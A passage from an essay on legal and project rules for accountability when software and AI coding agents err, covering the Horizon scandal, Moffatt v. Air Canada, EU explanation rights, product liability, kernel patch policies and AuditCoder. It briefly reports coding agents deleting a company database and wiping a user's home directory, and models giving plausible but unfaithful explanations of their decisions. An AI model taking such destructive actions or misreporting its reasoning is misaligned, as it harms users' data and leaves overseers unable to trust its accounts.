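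Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a design explanation being available and worth the effort of obtaining. One was available for the Boeing system, which engineers had chosen to make dependent on one sensor. Nobody can yet give a comparable account of why a network produced `date`. But the design of a coding agent includes more than its weights. At PocketOS, a token gave one program access to the whole account. This weakness was much like the single sensor, and people could have found and fixed it without understanding the model.

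Hill's argument depends on the claims that models are less predictable than people and that greater transparency would reduce the danger. The first claim is plausible when a company replaces its model every few months, because reviewers have little time to learn what mistakes the new one makes. But widespread use of the same model can be dangerous too, as when thousands of companies all get the same time-zone bug from it. As for the second claim, more testing may sometimes reduce the danger at least as well as more explanation.

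The case for a double standard is strongest where extra transparency is easy to provide. A team can save everything its agent reads and writes, and replay the task later. Recording everything a programmer reads and types would invade her privacy, and her work still couldn't be replayed. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy as a possible reason for a double standard but do not develop it. This reason would justify keeping fuller records of the agent's work than of the programmer's, even if both explained their errors equally accurately.

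## Law and project rules: who has to answer

A company can keep complete records and still not show them to the people its software has harmed. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many British post offices, had this problem. From 1999 the Post Office used a buggy accounting system called Horizon, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over money that Horizon showed as missing. Some of the people who wrote Horizon could have said what was wrong with it.

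### Convictions based on Horizon

Fujitsu supplied and maintained Horizon. When the system showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference, and often accused them of taking it. Some of these shortfalls came from bugs, including one much like the double charge. In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. She pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so her accounts showed a £24,000 shortfall.

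The BBC reported in July 2025 that more than 900 sub-postmasters had been wrongly accused. The Independent reported in *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* that around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

A rule of evidence made these convictions easier to obtain. As Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, courts in England and Wales presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't. In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to challenge this, and the prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But a sub-postmaster typically had only her own receipts and Horizon's printouts. The evidence of bugs was in Fujitsu's files, and the Post Office, her prosecutor, had much better access to them than she did.

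The law was once stricter. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti described section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, the year Horizon arrived. Chakrabarti argued that the presumption that replaced it had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

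Human experts did not make up for this. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The courts could question someone who understood the system, which nobody can do in the same way with a coding agent, and innocent people still went to prison. The High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls only in 2019, after a group of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

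A public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent, it concluded that Post Office bosses maintained the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office said it had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

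The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the harm and the compensation. The five volumes on who did what are not out yet, and in mid-November the inquiry's website still listed only Volume 1. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five were "some months away", partly because everyone he criticises has a right to respond first. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026), a post on a journalist's blog, reports that police are waiting for the remaining volumes before they recommend any charges.

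The victims have received money and an apology, but 26 years after the first prosecutions, they have no full official account of who was responsible. The program could be read, but the organisation that could have investigated its bugs was also the one demanding the money, and the courts let it rely on the computer's figures without showing that they were right. Both could happen again with a program written by a coding agent. Even if the agent's log recorded a failed test, that would not help a defendant who never saw the log.

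### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on reforming the presumption. In a press release, the government warned that making the prosecution prove that every device works correctly could slow down the many cases that use digital evidence, including rape cases.

Chakrabarti first proposed restoring section 69, then in March 2026 offered the House of Lords a milder version. It would still have removed the presumption, but courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the minister had sent him a comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered,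 and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. He pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. But the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, as Parallel Parliament records.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of judges and lawyers, writes those rules. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) note the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to the *1 May 2026 agenda*, the amendments are meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions. One of these, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when output depends on information a person supplied, and requires proof that the information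 was accurate.

That condition would not have helped much in Dalmellington, because the sub-postmaster had entered the right amount and Horizon's error came afterwards. Arbuthnot thanked the minister but said that her approach leaves in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the part of the rules that the draft would amend.

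The government's worry about delay is reasonable for a text message, where the main question is who sent it, but less so for a number that a program has calculated. In its call for evidence, the government considered treating the two separately, and this looks like the most promising compromise. In the billing case, the bank's record of two payments is unlikely to need expert analysis. If the company prosecuted an employee because its program calculated that money was missing, the program's code, known bugs and test results would be worth examining.

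Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. Abolishing the presumption would help such a person, but they would still need a right to see the records.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal dealt with a smaller error much more quickly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

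In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and did not have to check one page of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

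Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot had told him and could show what he had lost by believing it, so nobody had to find out why it gave the wrong answer. A confession from the chatbot, like the one at PocketOS, would not have changed the result.

The case was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which fits a false statement to a customer better than a bug in a billing program. Air Canada provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much care is enough. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might argue that it had been careful despite a rare false answer. But it could not expect to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, and blaming a coding agent for a double charge would probably fail too.

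### European rights to an explanation

In some situations, European Union law gives people a right to know how a decision about them was made, which they can't learn from compensation for an error alone. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

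A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her a poor risk using an automated check. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result.

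The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court did not accept secrecy as a general ground for refusing access. A company that wants to protect its method has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A court can therefore inspect the evidence even if the customer can't, whereas many sub-postmasters could not get a court to do so.

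A language model's self-explanation probably could not satisfy this judgment without further checks. Suppose a lender had a language model assess applications and then asked it why it had refused one. The reply would be concise and intelligible, but the court also required the principles *actually applied*, which a plausible reply may not describe. Asking the model what would have changed its answer is no more reliable, because in tests by Mayne's team models rarely found the smallest change that would alter their answers.

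An attribution score does come from running the model, but it is hard for a customer to use. If she learns that her income scored 0.3, she still doesn't know how much more she would have needed or, with some methods, whether more would have helped. The lender can answer her better by changing the income in her application, running the model again, and reporting the income at which the decision changes. She can understand an answer such as "€200 more a month would have been enough", and a regulator can check it. The lender would still have to describe its general procedure, such as which data it uses and whether a person reviews refusals.

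Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It applies to decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The organisation using the system must give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR rule mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, so Article 86 is likely to matter most where a person makes the final decision with a system's help.

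Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use the article should check the amended timetable.

A company could meet much of Article 86 from its records, without anyone understanding the network. It can say that software ranked the applicants, that a manager saw only the top 20, and that this applicant came 34th. The "main elements" of the decision are harder to explain if the manager simply followed the ranking, because the reasons for the ranking are then the reasons for the decision.

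Neither right would help customers find out about `last_charge.date()`. An agent's choice of code is not a decision about a person, and software that bills subscribers is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. These rights are meant for people whom a system has judged, which leaves out many people harmed by bugs.

### When a defect is too hard to prove

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with bugs. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Because it is a directive, member states have to pass national laws to implement it by that date. If a country is late, its residents can't use the new rules against a company until its parliament acts.

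A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This could be impossible if the system is opaque, so the directive makes it easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court can also presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

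Claude Code wiped one user's Mac by adding `~/` to a list of things to delete. If this happened under the new rules to a consumer in France who lost her family photographs, the log would make her claim plausible, and the court could order the company to hand over test results and earlier reports of similar deletions. If the company refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. It would also do so if she showed that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use had caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

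If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that she typed the command herself.

The directive therefore makes a system's opacity count against the company, whereas in the Horizon cases anything the victims could not prove about the computer counted against them. A company can better defend itself if it can replay the incident or has kept good logs, so it has a reason to keep such logs.

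Many losses from coding errors fall outside the directive, however. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so customers charged twice would have to rely on their contract or on other law. PocketOS could not claim under it for its deleted database, because the data was professional. A consumer who can restore lost photographs from a free backup also has no loss to claim for. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which includes much of the code that companies build on.

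### Who signs a patch

Courts rarely get involved in whether a project should accept a change, so volunteers and companies that share code have written their own rules. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has long required a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name on every patch. By adding it, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, as set out in a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin.

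The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify the text. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it, and take full responsibility for it. They should also disclose the tool and model version they used in an "Assisted-by" line.

The signature identifies someone who has to answer other developers' questions and who will lose their trust if the answers are poor. It doesn't guarantee that this person understands the patch. A contributor could sign the billing comparison after a quick look, and if someone asked why it doesn't convert the time zone, she might have to ask the agent. The rule gives her a reason to find out beforehand. If one version of a model turns out to produce a particular bug, the line about assistance could help developers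 search the project's history for patches made with that version, though only if contributors have been honest.

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, uses the same certificate but in 2025 adopted a much stricter policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. QEMU's developers reasoned that nobody knew the copyright status of such code, so contributors could not credibly certify that they had the right to submit it. People could still use AI to study the code or look for bugs, as long as none of the AI's output ended up in the patch.

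Both projects were mainly concerned with where code comes from. The kernel's rules leave that judgment to the person who signs, while QEMU decided that nobody could sign for AI-generated code. Such a ban is hard to enforce because the billing lines look the same whoever wrote them. Like the kernel's disclosure rule, QEMU's policy depended on contributors telling the truth, but it gave those who had used an agent more reason to hide it.

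Neither rule entitles anyone to compensation for a failure. The kernel's licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows. A user who loses data to a kernel bug can find out who signed the patch, but will not usually get any money from them.

### What vendors promise

The companies that sell coding agents could be made to pay, but they use their contracts to try to keep the amount small. In its US consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI provides the service "as is", tells users to check its output, and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who paid $20 a month over that period, the limit would be $240. Nissenbaum described this barrier to accountability in 1996, and it has changed very little since.

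OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all offered, subject to conditions, to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but they have not made a similar general offer for bugs. One reason may be that they can estimate the cost of copyright claims more easily than the cost of failures in their customers' software. Customers also have more control over bugs than over infringement. They can test the code and decide whether to release it, but they have no practical way to compare it with all of the model's training data.

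That reason doesn't apply when an agent deletes data before anyone can review the command. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer who loses photographs. A business that loses its database doesn't have this protection and must rely on the contract it negotiated or on any limits its national law places on terms that exclude liability.

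### What developers say they own

The contracts and the kernel's rule both leave responsibility with the person who uses the agent, whether or not developers accept this. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that introduces a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. A developer approves the change without reading it closely, the program crashes, and a student can't enrol. Camargo argues that the model produced the faulty expression and that the developer's approval did not make her its author. But this doesn't settle who should have caught the error, who owed the student a working service, or who has to restore it, and these questions may have different answers.

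Camargo also summarises *Whose Code Is It?*, a 2026 study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. As the AI contributed more, participants felt less ownership of the code and gave the AI more of the credit. Their willingness to be accountable for software in actual use changed comparatively little.

This is encouraging for rules like the kernel's, since people seem able to accept responsibility for code they don't feel they wrote. But people face no consequences for saying so in a study. Camargo points out that no evidence yet shows whether people attribute code the same way after it fails as after it succeeds. For example, a developer who calls the billing program her own at release may attribute it to the agent once complaints arrive.

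Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied experienced developers by analysing the writings of four well-known programmers who had adopted coding agents early, then surveying a wider group in 2026. In 2025, the four kept decisions about a program's purpose and architecture for themselves. Agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives but not make the decisions, and accountability was "firmly human". Ververs and colleagues found that this was still fundamentally true in 2026, although agents were doing much more of the work.

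The researchers chose the four for their skill and reputation, and they don't claim that their survey represents developers in general. They also found that developers disagree about what it means to collaborate with an agent, and they expect this to cause conflict in teams. The disagreement could also leave gaps in responsibility. If one developer thinks testing is the agent's job and her colleague thinks it is shared, each may assume that someone has tested the code for a customer in Tokyo.

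Camargo proposes assigning these duties before anything fails. Somebody must have the authority to stop a release, and somebody must question the evidence that the program works. That evidence should come from what the user needs, not from the generated code. One of Camargo's examples for the enrolment service is a test to check that retrying doesn't cause a duplicate enrolment or charge. A similar test might have caught the billing bug if the team had run it for customers in several time zones.

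### Records made while the code is written

A signature shows who accepted a program, but a reviewer may also want to know what each part was supposed to do. According to a survey by the software company Sonar, 38% of developers say AI-generated code takes more effort to review than their colleagues' code. Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), who cite the survey in *AuditCoder*, built a system that writes a program and a record of it at the same time.

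AuditCoder first divides the task into parts and gives each one an identifier, a goal and a statement of what it must guarantee. Every piece of code belongs to exactly one part, and AuditCoder records check results and later repairs under that part's identifier. For the billing program, one part might be "skip customers who have already paid", with a guarantee of one charge per due date in the customer's time zone. A reviewer who looked up the faulty comparison would find that guarantee beside it and could see that the code did not meet it.

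Huang and colleagues tested the system on 200 programming tasks. On average, 97.25% of the final records for individual parts had all the main fields filled in. A complete record can still be wrong. The checks on individual parts in these runs were a language model's judgments, so a model that overlooked time zones when it wrote the code might overlook them again when it checked it.

A different test gives better evidence that the records are useful. The researchers planted faults in working programs. The system chose a section to repair in 93 cases, and in 88 of them that section contained the faulty part. In the main test, 52 programs failed. The system attempted 44 repairs, and 30 of the repaired programs passed tests it had not seen.

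AuditCoder uses the word "responsibility" for the link between code and a planned part of the program, and that link does not name a person. The record can help an investigator find the faulty part and compare it with the plan, but a company would have to add the names of those who approved the plan and released the program.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | What it requires | From whom | Whether anyone must establish why the error arose |
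|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption about computers, England and Wales | Evidence that the computer may have been wrong | The person challenging it, often the defendant | No, but it is hard to raise doubt without some idea of the fault |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Compensation | The company whose website it was | No |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An explanation of the procedure actually applied | The company that made the automated assessment | It must explain the decision, whether or not it was an error |
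| Article 86 of the AI Act | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The organisation using the system | Only as far as the reasons are main elements of the decision |
| Product Liability Directive | Evidence and compensation | The manufacturer | No, if the court presumes the defect and the causal link |
| Linux kernel | A signature and a disclosure of AI help | The person submitting the patch | No |
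| QEMU's 2025 policy | A signature, and no AI-generated code | The person submitting the patch | No |
| Vendors' terms | Checking by the user, with a limit on what the vendor pays | Mostly the user | No |

Most of these rules work without an accurate account of what happened inside the model. The law has long made companies pay for the errors of employees whose thoughts no court could inspect. In the billing case, customers can get a refund by showing a bank statement with two payments for one month. The company then decides whether to bear the cost or try to recover it from the agent's vendor. In recovering it, the contract terms will probably matter more than the agent's stated reasons.

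The two European rights to an explanation are the exception. A fluent but unfaithful self-explanation could undermine these rules most easily, because the person who receives it usually can't test it. Someone refused a loan, for example, has seen the result of only one application, while the lender can run the model as often as it likes. A regulator could check whether the explanations were true if it asked lenders to keep the results of such runs along with the explanations they sent out.
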